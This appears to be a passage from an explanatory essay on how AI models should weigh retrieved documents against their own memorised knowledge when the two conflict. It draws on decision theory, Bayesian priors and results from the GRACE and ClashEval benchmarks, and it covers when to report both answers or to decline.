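A harder problem is that the person asking may not know that the model has to choose between sources. A patient asking for the current dose of a drug can't tell the assistant to distrust a retrieved page without already knowing that the page is outdated. The task determines what counts as a right answer, but for questions about the real world, the model still has to find out which source gives that answer.

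OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. An early version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, ranks platform instructions first, followed by those from the developer, the user and tools. By default, it treats quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as untrusted data, and any instructions inside them as information rather than commands. An instruction on a retrieved web page to delete a file would therefore have no authority.

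That rule covers commands, but the conflicts here are about facts. A page giving 40 mg contains no command. The word "untrusted" suggests that the model shouldn't automatically accept the page's figure, but it doesn't provide a method for choosing between 40 mg and 20 mg.

Other parts of the Model Spec are more relevant to this question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company's own consumer products to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, which is a reason not to repeat an outdated dose. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report that an update on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

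### Reporting both answers

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argue that a model should notice a conflict, identify the claim in dispute, and give a separate answer from each source so that the user can make an informed choice. This prevents the model from choosing a source without telling the user, and it is the only one of the four positions that rules out mixing the sources without saying so.

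One study tested GPT-3.5 on about 9,000 subjects. The model first wrote a short description of each subject from memory, and software then changed a name, date or number in it, or swapped the subject for another. When asked whether the altered text conflicted with its memorised knowledge, the model detected only 14% of the conflicts, compared with 64% when it used step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers also told the model to give two answers to the same question, one from the context and one from its own knowledge. It gave both expected answers in 3.1% of cases with the simplest prompt and 56.9% with the best one, which told it to use each source alone and repeated the question in between. The expected answer from memory was the one the model gave without any context, whether or not it was true.

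Later models still tend not to report disagreements, even when the documents contain both answers and no recall is needed. In *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025), Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues tested eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some replies picked one answer, some tried to reconcile incompatible answers, and others declined to answer. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) found that seven models still fell short on such conflicts and favoured evidence that came earlier in the input.

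Reporting both doses is most useful for the medical page, provided the answer includes the dates. For example, the answer could say, "A 2009 page gives 40 mg, but regulators later lowered the maximum to 20 mg." Without the dates, the patient can't tell which dose is current, even though the model had that information.

For the satirical article, two balanced answers would make a joke look like one side of a medical debate, so the model should explain that the article is satire. For the handbook and the novel, the user didn't ask for the second answer.

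### When to commit to an answer

The right source depends first on whether the task is to state a fact about the world or to report what a text says. If the question is about the world, the model still has to follow the document, follow its memory or decline to choose between them. *Don't Pick a Winner* treats this choice as a problem in decision theory.

It gives a system 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If $q$ is the probability that the best available answer is right, the expected score for giving it is

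$$q - (1 - q) = 2q - 1.$$

This is above zero only if $q$ is more than 50%, so the system should decline below that point.

The rule assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, which is seldom true of drug doses. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, the expected score is $q - c(1 - q)$, and the system should answer only if

$$q > \frac{c}{1 + c}.$$

With $c = 9$, it would have to be more than 90% sure.

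### Why one fixed rule can't be best everywhere

Let $\pi$ be the share of documents that give the right answer, among those that give one. A rule that someone fixes in advance has some average score $S(1)$ on right documents and another, $S(0)$, on wrong ones. In a collection that mixes them, its score is

$$S(\pi) = \pi S(1) + (1 - \pi) S(0),$$

which is a straight line in $\pi$.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and the document is right with probability $\pi$. Always following the document then scores $2\pi - 1$ on average. If memory is right on 70% of questions, whatever the document contains, always following memory scores 0.4 on average.

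| Share of right documents | Follow the document | Follow memory | Follow either at random | Best of these |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.9 |

The best score, shown in the last column, stays flat up to 70% and then rises, so its curve is convex (it bends upwards). Each fixed rule matches the best score over part of the range and falls below it elsewhere. Evidence about individual questions can raise the best score further, but the paper proves that its curve always stays convex and never falls below any fixed rule.

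The proof assumes that collections differ only in their share of correct documents, so correct documents must be equally easy to recognise in each collection, and the model must be equally knowledgeable about the questions. Achieving the best score also requires knowing $\pi$.

A "fixed" rule can still use evidence, such as a page's date and publisher, as long as it ignores $\pi$. If such evidence always identified the right source, one fixed rule would be best in every collection. The theorem therefore shows only that knowing $\pi$ can't hurt a system that uses it properly. Experiments are needed to show how much it helps.

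### An example with two collections

To use $\pi$ for a single conflict, a system needs a prior for each source, which is the probability it assigns to that source being right before looking at the evidence in the case. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of seeing the evidence if that source is right, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose a page and a model disagree about the year of a film, and the model gives the same year every time someone asks it without the page. Say this pattern has a probability of 0.4 if memory is right, 0.1 if the page is right and 0.1 if neither is. Here are the probabilities before and after this evidence, for two collections with invented priors:

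| Which is right | Chance of the evidence | Unreliable collection | Reliable collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The document | 0.1 | 60% → 32% | 85% → 65% |
| Memory | 0.4 | 30% → 63% | 10% → 31% |
| Neither | 0.1 | 10% → 5% | 5% → 4% |

For memory in the unreliable collection, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.4}{0.60 \times 0.1 + 0.30 \times 0.4 + 0.10 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.12}{0.19} \approx 0.63.$$

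The system should answer from memory in one collection and from the document in the other, even though the page, the model and the evidence are the same. With priors of 76%, 19% and 5%, each source would have a 48% probability of being right, and the system should decline to choose. If a wrong answer lost three points, the threshold for answering would be 75%, and the system should decline in all three cases.

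### Testing the argument on GRACE

The GRACE benchmark tests this with questions about Wikidata. Each question has four versions of its context, which is a set of linked facts. One version has the correct facts, one lacks a fact needed for the answer, one replaces the right answer with a wrong one, and one has both the right and the wrong answer. The question and the model's closed-book knowledge stay the same, so any change in the result comes from the context.

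They tested thirteen methods on 675 questions, running each method with Qwen3.5-35B, Llama 3.1 8B or both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones for plain reading, two of the methods described earlier, and their own system.

| Model and method | Right answer in context | Needed fact missing | Wrong answer in context | Both answers in context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
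| Qwen, plain reading | 70.5 | 37.3 | −63.9 | 46.5 |
| Qwen, Astute RAG | 40.1 | 24.6 | −8.4 | 30.4 |
| Qwen, new system | 64.3 | 44.1 | 17.9 | 55.0 |
| Llama, plain reading | 55.7 | 31.7 | −19.1 | 41.8 |
| Llama, AdaCAD | 66.8 | 37.3 | −61.5 | 17.3 |
| Llama, new system | 57.6 | 37.6 | −4.1 | 48.9 |

None of the thirteen existing methods did well with both right and wrong contexts. Methods that follow the context performed much worse when it was wrong, and methods that start from memory missed much of the benefit when it was right.

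AdaCAD, which favours the context more strongly when the context changes the model's predictions more, scored higher than any other method on Llama when the context was right. But on the 267 questions that Llama could answer unaided and for which the context was wrong, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for plain reading. The two methods found the right answer about equally often (12.7% for AdaCAD and 12.0% for plain reading). Plain reading declined to answer the other 68.2% of the questions, and AdaCAD answered most of those wrongly.

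### A large disagreement doesn't show who is right

AdaCAD uses the divergence between the model's predictions with and without the document, which stays the same if the two predictions are swapped. *Don't Pick a Winner* proves that a measure can't improve the choice between sources if its distribution among conflicts is the same whichever source is right.

On Llama, the average divergence with wrong contexts was 0.345 when the model's closed-book answer was right and 0.343 when it was wrong. (The highest possible value is 0.69, because AdaCAD's code uses natural logarithms here.) AdaCAD lost more on these contexts as the divergence grew.

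This supports the argument but doesn't fully test it. Both averages come from cases where the document is wrong, one with the model's memory right and the other with it wrong too. The choice between sources also depends on cases where the document is right and memory is wrong, and the paper reports no separate average for those. Overall, divergence was somewhat higher with wrong contexts than with right ones, so high divergence is a weak sign that the context is wrong (AUROC 0.60). AdaCAD nevertheless follows the context more when divergence is higher.

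### A system with an adjustable prior

The researchers' own system collects evidence about memory separately from the context:

1. The model writes short notes on what it knows about the question and the retrieved facts. It does this six times, since it is likelier to repeat something it knows than something it has guessed.
2. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true.
3. The model reads the context and the notes, and writes what it finds in each and whether they conflict.
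4. A second trained component estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, adjusts it for the prior, and gives the best answer if its probability is above 50%.

The adjustment in the last step applies to answers from the context. If $P$ is the estimated probability and $\pi_0$ is the share of right contexts in training, the new probability $P'$ satisfies

$$\frac{P'}{1 - P'} = \frac{P}{1 - P} \times \frac{\pi / (1 - \pi)}{\pi_0 / (1 - \pi_0)}.$$

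The system was trained with $\pi_0 = 0.25$. If a user sets $\pi$ to 0.85, the odds that it answers from the context increase by a factor of 17, so a probability of 50% becomes 94%.

With the prior at 0.25, the system scored 45.3 over the four versions of GRACE on Qwen and 35.0 on Llama, while the best existing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5. The researchers then mixed right and wrong contexts in different proportions and set $\pi$ to the true share each time. With a quarter of contexts right, the system beat the best existing method for that mixture by 25.8 points on Qwen and 11.7 on Llama. With half right, it led by 21.3 and 4.4 points. With 90% right, its lead on Qwen was 3.5 points, too small to be reliable.

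Many retrieval systems probably return mostly correct documents, so they would gain much less than the headline scores suggest. The false facts in GRACE are also often absurd, such as the claim that Vladimir Lenin wrote *The Double Helix*. George Washington is the planted answer in 15% of the wrong contexts. A model can reject such errors more easily than a subtle one, such as a dose that is slightly too high.

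The system did less well on ClashEval, which has subtler errors in ordinary prose. On Qwen, it tied with Astute RAG. On Llama, it scored −29.1, behind a method that ignores the document and scored −9.5 by declining to answer 62% of the questions. That strategy suits a test in which 89% of the documents are wrong, but the method did far worse than the new system on the unaltered documents.

The gains also vanished when the model had too little memorised knowledge. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's closed-book answers were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 and plain reading scored 11.4. Raising the prior to 0.99 increased the system's score to 8.8.

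Performance was also worse on facts that change. When the context was right, the Qwen version scored 16.1 points lower than plain reading on questions about organisations, such as who owns or leads them.

### Who supplies the prior

The researchers knew the share of correct contexts in the GRACE mixtures because they had made the contexts. A developer would have to estimate it, for example by checking the answers in 100 retrieved documents. If 85 were correct, the true share would probably be between about 77% and 91%.

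However, the share of all documents that are right isn't the share that are right when they conflict with the model's memory. Suppose documents are right 95% of the time and memory 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and they never give the same wrong answer. The document alone is right on 9.5% of questions, memory alone on 4.5%, and neither on 0.5%. The document is therefore right in only $9.5 / 14.5 \approx 66\%$ of conflicts, and a developer who assumed 95% would trust it far too much.

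A single prior for a whole collection is also crude. The organisers' notice should get a higher prior for the date of the fair than a forum post. Old pages are less of a problem for a question about a river's length than for one about a drug's maximum dose. Someone who plants false documents can lower the share of accurate documents after the developer has measured it. A good system would therefore need different priors for different publishers, dates and kinds of question.

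Users could set the prior themselves, but few have a basis for choosing 0.6 over 0.85. The developer is in a better position to estimate reliability. Users are better placed to specify the task, which they can do by answering a question such as "Do you want an answer from the handbook only?"

### Knowing when memory deserves trust

Any rule that sometimes prefers memory needs the model to recognise what it doesn't know. On GRACE, the wording of the models' own claims gave some indication:

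| Wording of the claim from memory | Qwen: correct | Llama: correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I am confident" or similar | 79.9% | 70.9% |
| "I believe" or similar | 41.7% | 51.2% |
| "Not sure" or similar | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| No such wording | 58.7% | 61.1% |

In both models, claims worded more confidently were more often accurate. But the same wording corresponded to different accuracy in each model. Claims with "I believe" were correct less than half the time in Qwen and slightly more than half the time in Llama. Qwen gave no indication of confidence in 67% of its answers.

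These confidence estimates came from a network trained on notes from the same model. A network trained on Qwen's notes was much worse at judging Llama's. The component that chose the final answer didn't transfer well either. With Llama on ClashEval, it gave an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. A developer who changes the model or the type of document would therefore need to recheck how far to trust the model's memory.

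Huang and colleagues found that models were better at assessing their own knowledge than at assessing documents. GPT-4o mini had a combined score of 66.9% when the source was chosen by the model's confidence in its closed-book answer, and 53.2% when it was chosen by the model's confidence in the document's answer. This is a reason to consider a model's confidence in its memorised answer when deciding which source to follow.

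### What disclosure costs the reader

Reporting a conflict takes up space and attention, and some reports still leave the reader to resolve it. In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) recommend telling users about conflicts, with citations. When they asked GPT-3.5 about names shared by several people, it often said only that several people had the name and asked which one the user meant. They point out that the user would have to read every document to answer that question, and so gets no direct benefit.

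In the GRACE results, when the context was wrong, plain reading with Qwen gave a wrong answer without warning in 69.2% of cases, compared with 11.1% for the system that reports both sources. That system's output included the right answer 63.6% of the time, compared with 3.4% for plain reading.

The system also reported a conflict in 12.7% of cases where the context was right. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often the collection's contexts are wrong. If half are wrong, about 86% of the system's warnings point to a wrong context. If one in ten is wrong, only 40% do, and if one in twenty is wrong, 24% do. People who use an accurate collection would see mostly false alarms and might learn to ignore the warnings.

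The researchers counted what the output contained but did not test whether people read the warnings or acted on them. Only one in four ChatGPT users in the survey reported clicking through to links, which suggests that the answer itself should contain the warning, with enough detail to be useful to readers who don't open the linked page.

Such a warning can be short. The mixed answer to the bookseller takes 12 words, and a labelled one takes 28: "The organisers' notice gives 20 September as the opening date. It gives no deadline for stalls, but applications usually close four weeks earlier, which would be 23 August." The extra words would keep the bookseller from giving up on a stall. In an answer about the handbook, adding what other companies allow would only distract from the answer.
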